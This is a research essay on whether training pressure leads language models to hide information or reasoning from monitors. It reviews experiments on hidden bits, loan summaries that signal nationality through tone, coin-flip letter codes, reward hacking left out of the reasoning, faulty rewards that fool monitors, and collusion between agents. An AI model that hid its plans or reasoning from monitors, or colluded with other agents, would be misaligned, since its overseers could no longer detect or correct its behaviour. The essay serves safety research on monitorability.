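A small calculation supports the commenter. Suppose a right answer earns one point. Stating a fact plainly raises the chance of a right answer by s and costs c points, while hiding the same fact in the wording raises it by s′ and costs c′. The code earns more only if

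c − c′ > s − s′

A plain statement is nearly always at least as useful to later text as a code, so the right-hand side is rarely negative. If openness does not reduce reward, the code can at best earn the same reward as the plain statement. Even then, training would find the plain statement far more easily.

In replies in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Ray agreed that a model would mostly reason in the open when the reasoning is straightforward and human-like, but suggested two exceptions. First, researchers hardly penalised models for thinking at length in 2022, but Ray expected that this could change because of running costs. Second, some useful moves, such as coining a term or inventing a thought experiment, are unlikely under the reference model, so a model that makes them openly incurs a KL penalty, and a code might incur a smaller one.

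The KL exception looks weak. If the reference model would write a certain thought experiment once in a million outputs, a policy that always writes it diverges by 13.8 nats. The penalty is 0.69 points at a β of 0.05, but only 0.0014 at Ring-Zero's β of 0.0001. A short code is also limited to picking out something the reader already has, such as one of 18 election years. It can't explain a concept that is new to the network. Spelling the concept out in code would take many more bits, and each hidden bit adds at least a minimum amount to the KL divergence.

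### Short answers

The raters in the "42 × 42" example liked answers to be short as well as correct. Suppose a model has narrowed the product to two candidates, a right answer earns one point, and each token before the answer subtracts 0.01 points. The token counts below are rough.

| What comes before the answer | Tokens | Right answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
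| Full working in sentences | 60 | 100% | 0.40 |
| Bland preamble with a one-bit code | 8 | 100% | 0.92 |
| "1680 + 84" | 5 | 100% | 0.95 |

Under a length penalty, the code scores much higher than the full working but lower than open shorthand, because the penalty applies to the cover text too. Pressure to be brief strongly favours dropping a sentence about being a language model. The code would score highest if raters tolerated a polite preamble and marked down any visible arithmetic. For reward to favour the code, it therefore has to penalise visible working in particular, since a penalty on length alone mostly favours terse notes.

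Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested how a length penalty affects wording. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event could be described in two ways, one usually slightly shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". Without a KL penalty, even the weakest length penalty they tried made the model leave out "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions it had trained on, and the model showed the same preference in similar constructions it had not seen. A KL penalty slowed this shift but did not stop it.

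An optional "that" is just the kind of choice that could carry a hidden bit. People already use it to carry a little information, since they tend to include the word when what follows is hard to predict. A model that always omits it has lost that bit. In this experiment, then, the length penalty reduced the room for a code. (With neither penalty, the preference ended up anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed, so training can also fix a wording for no reason at all.)

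Clark and colleagues suspect that pressure to write densely helps explain why recent models' prose is hard to read. In the Olmo 3 family of open models, they found that unusual word pairs were most over-represented in the reasoning version, less so in the chat version and least in the base model. If that trend went far enough, it could lead to encoded reasoning, but not to steganography.

### Information that a later step cannot see

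The commenter did accept one case for hiding, in which a model takes notes on a passage and the same model then answers a question about the passage from the notes alone. The commenter expected hidden information to appear in such notes.

Withholding the passage gives the model a reason to communicate through its notes, but not to hide anything, because the notes can state the facts plainly. A code would help only if the notes ran out of room. Suppose the notes are limited to fifty words and the plain meaning already fills them. If twenty of those words each have an equally good synonym, the choice of synonyms could add another 20 bits to the plain statement, enough to pick one detail out of about a million. But the model could instead save space openly, by using abbreviations and dropping articles.

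One advantage of this case is that a model starting afresh from its notes has only the words and not the computation that produced them.

Ray proposed an experiment of this type, in which the first prompt contains a clue to a series of multiple-choice questions and later prompts leave it out. Researchers would measure the model's "edge" over one that never saw the clue. The commenter's objection applies to this design, because only the KL penalty discourages the model from writing "the answer is C" in the first step. An edge would show that the model had passed the clue on, but someone would still have to read the text to see whether the clue was hidden or stated openly.

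### Two models that may not say what they know

Models have a stronger incentive to hide information in their messages when they are rewarded for sharing it but penalised for stating it openly. For example, two models might set prices for rival shops. Each model's reward is its own shop's profit, and both shops earn more if both keep their prices up, but a filter deducts points for any message about prices. If coordination adds 0.4 points and the filter deducts 0.5, an open agreement loses 0.1, while a coded one that the filter misses gains the full 0.4. This is Lewis's signalling game with a penalty for using the one signal both players already understand.

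The pricing models might not need hidden messages to keep prices high. Each can see what the other charged yesterday, and they could learn to do it just by reacting to those prices. A code helps only with facts that neither can infer from the other's behaviour, such as a change in costs that hasn't yet affected the price.

The models also need to share a code. Another commenter on Ray's post suggested training the models separately to make it harder for a shared code to form, and Ray agreed that such barriers should help. Separate training would not stop two copies of the same model from sharing a code.

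### Penalties on content

A single model can face the same conflict. Roger and Greenblatt's election code raised agreement with users by 26 percentage points. Suppose stating the year openly would help just as much, but raters find it creepy and deduct 0.3 points. Ignoring any KL penalty, a model that states the year then scores 0.04 points lower than one that says nothing, while a model that uses the code scores 0.26 points higher.

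With a deduction of 0.1, the code would still earn more reward than the plain statement, 0.26 versus 0.16, but it would be much harder for training to reach. If the model states the year in 99% of its rollouts, a half-formed code can make a difference only in the other 1%. By the arithmetic of the two-state model, that multiplies the number of rollouts needed to detect the difference by 10,000. A mild penalty will therefore probably leave the plain statement in place, and a code can develop only when the penalty is heavy enough to remove that statement.

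A model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning has easier ways to respond than steganography. Suppose a model is meant to repair a program but can pass the tests without repairing it, a kind of shortcut that researchers call reward hacking. At first it discusses the shortcut in its chain of thought, and then training starts to penalise reasoning that mentions it. The model might drop the shortcut, as the developer wanted, or keep taking it and leave it out of the reasoning. It might also use steganography, writing innocent-looking reasoning whose wording still carries the plan, and rely on that wording later.

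A model uses steganography only if it encodes its plan in its reasoning, rather than leaving the plan out. People often take omission as evidence of steganography because the reasoning looks innocent in both cases. Rewording the reasoning while keeping its meaning should hurt the performance of a model that depends on a code, but not of one that has only stopped mentioning its plan.

Omission is also much easier to learn than a code, because the model only has to leave out a sentence and nothing has to be decoded. If the model can pick the shortcut in a single pass, it performs just as well without the sentence. A code has an advantage only when the penalised step is too long to do without writing something down.

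### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also accidentally acted on a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

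During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These numbers measure different things. If the 26% rise is roughly a rise in shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46, and the number it mentioned fell from 89 to about 80. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but used far fewer of the telltale words.

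Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. The mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall in this one. The comparison also shows that such a penalty can change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Google cites this run as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

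None of this is evidence of a code. The figures count what the model stopped mentioning, not whether the remaining words carried the missing information. Omission alone explains them. One in nine shortcuts was already silent at the start, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce and only had to increase the odds of silence by a factor of about four and a half. It would have had almost no examples of a code to reinforce.

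*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites Baker and colleagues (2025) for the point that optimising a chain of thought directly might make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its decisions.

### Rewards on the answer alone

Scoring only the answer does not fully protect the reasoning from reward pressure. The same network writes both, and the usual update applies the rollout's score to every token, including the reasoning tokens.

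Suppose raters never see the reasoning and deduct 0.3 points from answers that mention the user's age. Suppose also that answers mention age 40% of the time when the reasoning does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Mentioning age in the reasoning then lowers the reward by 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.09 points on average, so training makes such reasoning rarer, as if raters had penalised it directly. The effect fades if the model learns to keep age out of its answers even when its reasoning mentions it.

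Leaving the reasoning tokens out of the update would remove that route but leave others. The same weights produce both reasoning and answers, so a change that makes a topic less likely in answers can also make it less likely in reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes a less direct route, in which raters who see the reasoning let it influence their judgments, and a reward model trained on those judgments passes the preference on to the language model.

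In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) measured how a faulty reward based only on the output affects a model's reasoning. They trained three open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on three tasks, with either a correct reward or a faulty one. In the first task, the prompt set a word limit and the faulty reward went to answers that exceeded it. In the second, the model scored two answers that people liked equally, and the faulty reward was highest when the model favoured Gemini's answer over Claude's. In the third, the model wrote programs, and the faulty reward went only to those that passed some of the tests and failed others.

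The models with the faulty reward ended up doing the wrong thing 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. Another model, given the task and the chain of thought but not the output, flagged only 18% of those cases. The reasoning mostly continued to discuss the task in the prompt. Some models reasoned about how to stay within the permitted length, then wrote up to three times that much.

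This large gap between reasoning and behaviour arose without any penalty on the reasoning, and it doesn't require a hidden code. A network can learn to write too much, or to prefer one style of answer, without working anything out in its written reasoning. Yan and Hewitt then had a language model guess from sampled rollouts what the reward favoured, and they put the guess in the prompt during training. The monitoring scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the reasoning began to discuss the real reward explicitly, with lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution". That fits the commenter's view of openness, although the models may simply have been repeating what the prompt now told them.

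### How common these conditions are

Pressure for brevity is the easiest to find. Ray correctly guessed that developers would start to penalise long thinking, and published training methods now do so in several ways. *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025) gives shorter chains of thought a higher reward when several reach the right answer. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) penalises repetition before the answer and any text after it, but only if the answer is correct. Both methods make the reasoning denser, and neither exempts bland text used to hide a message.

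*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to rewarding a hidden code. Its method spreads the length penalty over the steps of a solution according to how much each one raises the model's own confidence in the correct answer. A step that adds nothing gets no credit. Because usefulness is measured by the model's confidence, a bland sentence that carried a working code would count as useful, although a person would see no reason for it. But a plain statement of the same fact would raise the model's confidence just as well, so the method doesn't favour the code.

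Developers routinely penalise content in final answers, training chat models to avoid things that users dislike or that could do harm. They probably penalise the reasoning directly much less often, at least on purpose. Google has a policy against such direct penalties and still found one in a training run, so a developer's stated policy does not prove that a given run had none. Penalties on answers that indirectly affect the reasoning are likely to be widespread but mild, and models tend to keep reasoning openly under mild penalties.

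It is harder to say how often training withholds information from a later step. An agent that works for hours and continues from its own summaries is in the note-taker's position, and any developer who rewards the final result also rewards good notes. But summaries usually have a generous length limit, and plain notes have the same advantages there as anywhere else.

Training most clearly favours a code when it rewards two models for sharing information they are forbidden to state openly. Researchers have deliberately created this condition in experiments. In ordinary training, it would require a conflict between a task and a rule, as with the two shops. Developers who train a team of agents on a common task generally want them to discuss it, and agents that can talk freely do not need a code.

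## Experiments that rewarded hidden or encoded text

In December 2023, soon after their paper came out, Roger and Greenblatt tried twice to get language models to invent a code instead of teaching them one. They rewarded the models directly for encoding a single hidden bit, so the code did not have to help with another task. Both attempts failed. Later experiments have been more successful, though mostly where the model already had something meaningful to build on.

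### A single hidden bit

In *Some negative steganography results* (2023), Roger used reinforcement learning to try to make GPT-2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, encode a colour in film reviews. He first trained it on reviews that opened with "This review is red" or "This review is blue", with the colours assigned at random. During reinforcement learning, a second model, BERT, received each review without its opening sentence and guessed the colour, and GPT-2's reward was BERT's accuracy. BERT was trained at the same time, with ten updates for each GPT-2 update. After 200 steps of 128 reviews each, BERT's guesses were still no better than chance. Reducing the KL penalty or changing how much BERT trained made no difference.

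Roger also rewarded positive reviews instead, as a control, and the writer quickly produced more of them. In a second control, he planted some words related to red or blue in the original training reviews. The writer learned to use these words more often, and BERT learned to detect them. So the training could strengthen a link between colour and wording, but it did not create one. A possible reason is that, in the two-state model with a batch of 128, the writer's signal is as large as the noise only if the reader already interprets a word correctly about 54% of the time.

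Greenblatt used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a far more capable model. OpenAI's training service accepted only examples to imitate, so he replaced reinforcement learning with repeated selection. One copy of the model answered ordinary instructions from users who gave their age as under or over 40, and he trained a second copy to guess the age group from the answer alone. He kept 500 answers for which the guess was right and GPT-4-Turbo detected no obvious hint about age, trained the first copy on them, and repeated the process. Progress stopped after six rounds, and the guesses were never significantly better than chance. When he allowed obvious hints, accuracy rose above 70%.

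Selection is hard to start for the same reason as reinforcement learning. A guesser at chance is right about half the time, so the answers Greenblatt kept in the first round probably had little in common. Training on 500 of them could still have strengthened some accidental pattern, as in Gwern Branwen's story, but apparently it did not.

Branwen himself found this a little surprising, noting that models of this size readily exploit accidental clues in their data, as the planted colour words had just confirmed. He wanted a positive control, a version of the experiment in which a simple code does form. Without one, nobody could tell whether codes are hard to learn or something was wrong with the training. He suspected the training, and wanted to start from a version that worked and remove one element at a time to see which ones a code needs. Greenblatt replied that his own selection method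 was weak, perhaps badly tuned, and probably the main problem.

The objection seems right. Roger's colour words were a positive control for much of the set-up, since they showed that the writer, the reader and the reward could work together, but they didn't show that the set-up could produce an arbitrary code. Planting a small meaningless habit, such as starting slightly more of the red reviews with "The", would have measured how strong an initial bias the training needed.

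Roger did not present the failures as strong evidence. The experiments took a couple of days, and he thought a better set-up, such as the ones AI companies use, would very likely succeed. He concluded that hiding one bit is harder than simple reinforcement learning tasks. He compared it to XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Neural networks can learn XOR, but they learn functions in which each input contributes separately much more easily. The comparison fits a new code because the value of each half depends on the other.

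### Messages with a natural link to the text

A year later, *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) reported that language models can develop steganography without being told to hide anything when developers specify a reward badly. The experiment used a dataset with biased labels, so models earned reward for passing on sensitive demographic information about people while another model oversaw the text.

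Mathew and colleagues produced hidden messages with ordinary reinforcement learning, which changed the models' weights. They also did so without changing the weights, by putting the results of earlier attempts into the prompt so that a model could propose a better strategy for the next round. When they tested this second method on question answering and programming, a single central model wrote the strategies for both the sender and the receiver, so the two halves of the code always changed together. This removes the difficulty that probably made Roger's experiment with reviews fail, but Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be a realistic form of training. They also found that rewording the text before it reached the receiver made longer messages less effective but did not reliably block a one-bit message.

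Roger noticed that the schemes learned through weight training looked understandable to people. He guessed that the senders' text had carried a faint trace of the message from the beginning, and that training taught the receiver to recognise the trace, strengthened it in the sender's writing, and gradually made it subtler. If so, the models had started with the equivalent of his planted colour words rather than inventing a code from nothing.

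Mathew and colleagues thought this was possible but had not tested it in their final set-up. In an early experiment with GPT-2, they froze the sender and trained only the receiver, which found a small signal. When they froze the receiver and trained only the sender, performance did not meaningfully improve. They also reported that learning tended to be easier on the Uni dataset than on the Gender dataset, and that the final texts often seemed related in meaning to the message.

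Some of the Gender runs look more like Branwen's story. They stayed at chance for a while and then improved suddenly, which the researchers offered as possible evidence that random variation had started the code. But a very small initial link would produce the same plateau and sudden rise, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish between the two explanations. Roger proposed a better test, giving the fully trained receiver some texts from halfway through training. If it read them much better than the receiver from that stage could, the sender had already been leaving a signal that the receiver had not yet learned to recognise.

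### The loan applications

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Google DeepMind in which one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was both writer and reader. The model first summarised a loan application, then read only that summary and accepted or rejected the application. A frozen copy of the model scored each summary for any mention or suggestion of nationality, with a penalty of zero to one point.

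The applications were artificial. In 70% of them, the correct decision followed from whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses. In all of them, it followed from nationality, because the researchers labelled every Welsh applicant "accept" and every English one "reject". A right decision earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, so the best average reward without using nationality was

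0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Ordinary reinforcement learning took the model beyond this, although the summaries incurred almost no penalty (less than 0.002 points). The researchers then swapped the nationalities in the applications, leaving all other details and the labels unchanged. The model's reward fell sharply, so nationality was affecting its decisions. Since the second step received only the summary, the summary must have carried that information.

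For comparison, Farquhar and colleagues trained the same model on the same data, with the same penalty, using their own method, MONA. MONA rewarded the summary only for its own score, not for the decision that followed. The MONA-trained model reached about 0.4 and stayed there, and swapping nationalities hardly affected it. This control shows that the hidden message depended on rewarding the summary for the decision.

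The model conveyed the message through the tone of its summaries. Their format and facts stayed much the same throughout training, but for an English applicant the model came to describe the same finances in more doubtful terms, or to dwell on missing information. Tone is a natural signal because any reader is more likely to turn down an application after a gloomy summary. A person checking one summary would see a cautious assessment and have no reason to connect it with nationality.

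Whether this counts as a code depends on the stage of training. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with those of the model in training. Early on, the untrained copy did almost as well, so the summaries relied on responses to tone that Gemini already had. Later, the trained model did much better, which the researchers interpret as the two steps learning to coordinate. This measure is rough because models trained with MONA had a similar advantage just from learning to make good decisions on neutral summaries. But the untrained copy also got worse at reading the later summaries, which would be expected if the signal was becoming more private.

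In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned extra points for mentioning nationality. It still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think this happened because Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the experiment, so explicit mentions were rare during training and could seldom be rewarded.

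This weakens the argument that a code can develop only where reward penalises openness. A model is normally far more likely to use plain English than a code, but it loses that tendency on a subject it has already learned to avoid. Reinforcement learning on a later task may then lead it to indirect wording first, even if open wording would earn more reward. The opportunity to hide information can therefore come from a habit that developers taught the model earlier, for good reasons, rather than from the current reward.

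### Two agents and an unstable code

Farquhar and colleagues also describe an experiment that did not work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a private limit on what it could pay, and an agent that won below its limit earned the difference. Each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions, so they could have earned much more if they had been able to tell each other whose limit was higher and let that agent win at a very low price.

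During training, the agents tried several ways to coordinate. In the variations that allowed comments, they sometimes stated their limits openly or hinted strongly at them. They also used the opening bid as a signal. Their rewards rose when they coordinated, but the arrangements never lasted, and the agents went back to bidding up to their limits. Farquhar and colleagues attributed this to problems with the training, which had to handle long episodes and updates from two agents at once. The agents found a code and were rewarded for using it, but they didn't both keep using it long enough for training to make it a habit.

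Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025), in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, had partial success with separate writers and readers. They used reinforcement learning to train models to develop their own schemes, rewarding accurate recovery of the message. The best of the open models they trained conveyed messages containing four bits of entropy with up to 60% accuracy. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time if all 16 possible messages were equally likely, so the models had learned something, but their code was far from reliable. Karpov and colleagues call the abilities of current models rudimentary, and found that giving models explicit instructions for a hiding method markedly improved capacity.

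### Coin flips as a test of exploration

In the experiments described so far, models passed on information they already had. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* (2025) describes an attempt to get a model to compute using its own symbols. Robert McCarthy and Vasil Georgiev ran the experiments, which later became part of a longer paper by Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*.

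The researchers told Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, which side of a coin was up at the start and whether each flip in a series changed the side. The model had to give the final side. Normally it would write "heads" or "tails" after every flip. The researchers rewarded a correct final answer and subtracted a penalty that grew with the number of times these words or their initials appeared in the reasoning. The prompt did not suggest replacing the words with anything else.

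The researchers made the task easier in several ways. The penalty began only after the model had learned the basic task, and it applied to the full words before the initials. Very short answers lost points, so the model couldn't escape the penalty by writing nothing. In early runs the model's outputs had become almost identical, so the researchers set the bonus for variety at 20 times its default. They also sampled at a slightly higher temperature.

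Even so, only one of the three final runs succeeded within six hours of training. In that run, the model replaced the forbidden words with other letters and kept answering correctly. Models in other runs during the project had found different pairs of letters, but many had found none.

The failures surprised the researchers because the reward gave partial credit for the code. By their formula, writing six forbidden initials lowered the reward by about 0.33 points, and replacing one of them raised it by about 0.05. The KL penalty was also too weak to be much of an obstacle. At their weight of 0.001, it subtracted only 0.014 points for a letter that the reference model would choose once in a million times. Yet the reward could stop rising while the model kept writing the same initials.

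Three pieces of evidence suggest that the problem was exploration:

- When the prompt told the model which words to use as substitutes, it learned quickly and consistently.
- The successful runs often stalled and then improved sharply, as if the model learned fast once it had come across a solution.
- Adding ready-made solutions to the training batches sped up learning, and it sped up more as their share rose towards a tenth.

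The last of these is the most informative because it changed only how often a good solution appeared during training, not the task or the reward. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found the same dependence with the key and the hammer.

To check that the marks mattered, the researchers took a trained model and forced its reasoning to begin with a fixed mark. They tested 320 problems for each condition:

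| Start of the reasoning | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 98% |
| The usual opening, without a mark | 98% |
| First fixed mark | 50% |
| Second fixed mark | 56% |
| Third fixed mark | 55% |

A fixed mark will be wrong for about half of all problems, so a model that relied on it completely would be right about half the time, and the model's actual accuracy was close to that. In the transcripts the researchers read, the model seemed to accept the mark and continue from there. This is much better evidence than a readable substitute alone, because it shows that the model was using the letters to keep track of the coin.

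### Words the model never saw penalised

Skaf and colleagues next examined whether a model would learn to replace penalised words in general or only learn specific replacements. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about what characters in short stories know and believe, and penalised it for using the characters' names in its reasoning. They then tested it on stories with names that had not appeared in training.

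In both sets of stories, the model used fewer names, and replacements such as nicknames and initials appeared almost as soon as the penalty began. Its scores dipped when the names first disappeared and recovered as the replacements became more common, which suggests that the replacements were helping. But the researchers did not repeat the test with forced marks here, and some of the published examples look more like confusion than a code. In one, the model treats a name in the question as a typing error and answers about a different character.

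Skaf and colleagues worry that a habit learned from a harmless penalty could carry over to cases where it matters more. Their result makes that plausible for avoiding penalized text, but it is less informative about codes. The model already knows that "Addy" might be Addison, so it can extend the habit to a new name without learning anything further. An arbitrary code like the one Roger and Greenblatt taught would need a new entry for every new item, and the reader would have to know that entry too.

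An early version of the experiment also showed how easily the prompt can steer exploration. The instructions asked for final answers in lower case, and the model began writing names in lower case too, which reduced the penalty. The researchers removed the instruction to see what the model would learn without that hint.

### Substitution or steganography?

A commenter on the coin-flip study objected that the encoding wasn't really steganography because there was no secret key, so someone who examined the reasoning could in principle work out the system. The commenter also suggested that one pair of letters stood for "same" and "different". If so, the code wasn't arbitrary, and the same model might have understood it if asked to check the text.

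It does count as steganography under the definition Skaf and colleagues use. They call reasoning steganographic to a given monitor if the monitor can't detect it and the model needs it to solve the problem. Their monitor was a list of forbidden words, so any word not on the list was hidden from it.

That definition is consistent but makes steganography very easy to achieve. A person reading a numbered list of flips with one letter after each would immediately see that the letters recorded something, and could probably work out what. The text doesn't look innocent, so this is substitution. Schulz and colleagues likewise class the result as encoded reasoning and note that it stays legible.

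A second task shows the model's strong tendency to use meaningful substitutes. The same 3-billion-parameter model had to do long multiplications without using a list of banned words and symbols for multiplying. The researchers extended the list from one entry to about 70, and each time the model found another way to express multiplication, in training runs of one to two hours. In the coin-flip task, where the model mostly had to settle on letters with no obvious connection to the old words, two of the three final runs had not succeeded after six hours.

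### Unreadable mathematics

If the hard part of steganography is making text look innocent, a model might do better without that requirement. In *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* (2025), Roger rewarded a base model with 1.5 billion parameters for solving mathematics problems correctly with reasoning that did not look like mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how unreadable the reasoning was. Roger told the model in the prompt that its reasoning did not have to be understandable.

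Roger trained the model for up to 4,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts per step, a total of about 4 million rollouts and a billion tokens. The model never found a notation that was both unreadable and useful. In some runs, it produced gibberish and answered about as well as it could have without reasoning. In another, it kept reasoning in ordinary language. With a weaker version of the rater, it raised its score without developing a new notation.

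This is harder than the coin-flip task, where the model needed to replace only two words. A general notation for mathematics must express many different things, and a half-finished one may lose more from wrong answers than it gains from being unreadable. Roger used a smooth rating that rewarded partial progress towards unreadable text, whether or not the text still helped the model. He warns that the model was weak and the training was small in scale. One commenter predicted that it was between 10 and 1,000 times too small for the task.

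### What went with success

The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the starting conditions line up well with the results.

| Experiment | Model | What the model had to start from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review colours | GPT-2-large | Nothing | Not learned |
| Review colours, planted words | GPT-2-large | Words related to the colours | Learned |
| User's age, no obvious hints | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Nothing obvious | Not learned |
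| User's age, hints allowed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Obvious hints | Over 70% accuracy |
| Loan applications | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Tone that already affected decisions | Learned |
| Multiplication | Qwen, 3 billion | Other expressions for multiplying | Learned each time |
| Coin flips | Qwen, 3 billion | No suggestion | 1 of 3 final runs |
| Coin flips, substitutes in prompt | Qwen, 3 billion | A ready-made code | Learned quickly |
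| Unreadable mathematics | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Permission only | Not learned |

The clearest pattern is that training generally succeeded when the model could use words or a tone whose effect it already understood, and was slow or failed when the model had to learn an arbitrary connection. Mathew and colleagues' senders probably belong with the successes that had a natural link, and Roger made the same point when he added their result to his post. The two-state model predicts this pattern, which also means that the easiest codes to learn are the ones a careful reader is most likely to guess.

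Rewarding hidden information was not enough on its own. Roger's review writer had a direct incentive to hide information but did not learn to do it. The reversed sign in the loan experiment showed that success did not always depend on a penalty for stating the information plainly.

Variety in the output probably matters, but nobody has isolated its effect here. McCarthy and Georgiev preserved variety because their early runs had failed without it, but they changed several other settings at the same time and say they did not test which of the changes were useful.

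There is even less evidence on model size. GPT-3.5-Turbo failed at a task similar to one at which GPT-2-large succeeded with planted words, so size doesn't make up for the lack of such a starting point, at least under a weak training method. In a quick trial of the coin-flip experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model gave results much like those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models have learned more associations and could find a subtle one that a small model lacks, but these experiments don't test that.

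The messages were also far shorter than the 25-bit preamble that Branwen imagined. Nationality, a coin's state and an age group each take one bit. Karpov and colleagues' messages carried four bits, but arrived intact only some of the time.

Roger had heard of other people who tried similar experiments, failed, and didn't write them up, so the published record probably makes codes look easier to learn than they are. But nearly all of this work used small models and short runs, which may make codes look harder to learn. McCarthy and Georgiev's three final runs each used two graphics processors for six hours, and a frontier company can use far more computing power.

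## Why hiding a computation is harder than hiding a message

Most of the experiments that rewarded hidden text tested steganographic messaging rather than steganographic reasoning. The coin-flip study, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, did involve a calculation, but its marks were plainly visible.

Schulz and colleagues compared hiding a message with hiding a computation by giving models the same task with and without a calculation. The models did much worse with the calculation, except when the cover text had many choices that didn't matter.

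### The same task with and without a calculation

Each test combined an ordinary request, such as a school mathematics question, with an unrelated calculation and a code for recording the state of that calculation in the answer. Most of the codes used formatting and did not change the meaning of the text.

In the simplest calculation, the model receives a list of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the total so far is even (0) or odd (1). For the list 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, the states are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The model has to record these five states, in order, in its answer to the mathematics question.

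In steganographic messaging, the prompt supplied the states and the model only had to record them in a cover text. In encoded reasoning, the model had to work out the states itself, but it wrote them as a row of odd words with no cover text. Steganographic reasoning required the model to work out the states and hide them in a cover text. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the answers without knowing the code and rated from 1 to 10 how much of the text seemed out of place.

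Schulz and colleagues measured what share of the states could be recovered from the text and, in some tests, whether the model's final answer to the calculation was right. They compared its final answers with those it gave when it wrote nothing first and when it reasoned openly. The first comparison is more important because if the model can get the answer without writing anything first, a right answer doesn't show that it needed the hidden marks.

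All of this took place in the model's final answer, with chain of thought switched off so that models' limited control over it would not affect the results.

### What a network can work out in silence

A weakness of using odd-or-even totals as a test is that the model could record every state correctly without ever reading a mark back. Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, works on all the tokens at once. The order of the 1s doesn't affect their total, so the network can count them in parallel.

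For this reason, Schulz and colleagues also used a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, and each move either shifts every cup one place along, with the last cup moving to the front, or swaps two pairs of cups. The order of the moves matters. For example, if the ball is under the first cup and the double swap exchanges the first two cups and another pair, a shift followed by the swap returns the ball to the first place, while the swap followed by a shift leaves it in the third.

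The rearrangements that these moves can produce form a group called A₅. It is the smallest "non-solvable" group, which roughly means that it can't be broken down into layers of simple counting. As *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) explains, Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking such a group is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. If a widely believed conjecture holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for sequences of every length. It can if it writes down intermediate steps and the number of steps grows with the length of the sequence.

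Experiments broadly agree with the theory. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), transformers without written steps mostly scored about 20% on a similar five-object task, no better than guessing at random among five answers.

But the theory is about long sequences, and Schulz and colleagues used short ones. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) identifies two methods that language models learn for following shuffled objects. One combines neighbouring moves, then combines the results, and so on. Ten moves need only about four rounds of this, and a large network has more than enough layers for that. The other method first rules out some outcomes by checking whether the shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of exchanges. This check doesn't help with the five cups, because every permitted move amounts to an even number of exchanges.

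The type of network matters too. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) trained small models on sequences of 8 to 256 updates to a set of variables. When the updates included swaps, transformers didn't fully learn the task even at the lengths they had trained on, but networks with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from one token to the next, did. The theory is therefore a less reliable guide to Nemotron-3-Super, one of the models Schulz and colleagues trained, because it mixes transformer layers with recurrent ones.

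### Learning to use a supplied code

The researchers first tested eight frontier models on ten-step calculations, prompting them with a description of the code and two worked examples. Several models could hide a message they were given accurately and inconspicuously. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, recorded 87% of the values correctly in text that GPT-5-mini rated 1.2 out of 10. When they also had to do the calculation, models either recorded the states obviously or wrote innocent-looking text with most of the states wrong.

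GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the eight models. It could hide a message when given only the description, and it improved at encoded reasoning after a few examples. Examples did not improve its steganographic reasoning on the cup game, where it never did better than when it answered without writing out any reasoning.

Schulz and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, using a five-step odd-or-even calculation. The reward was the share of states the model recorded correctly, reduced in proportion to GPT-5-mini's suspicion score, with no KL penalty. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about 100 training steps (6,400 rollouts). Steganographic reasoning stalled, with an accuracy of 69% after 760 training steps (about 49,000 rollouts).

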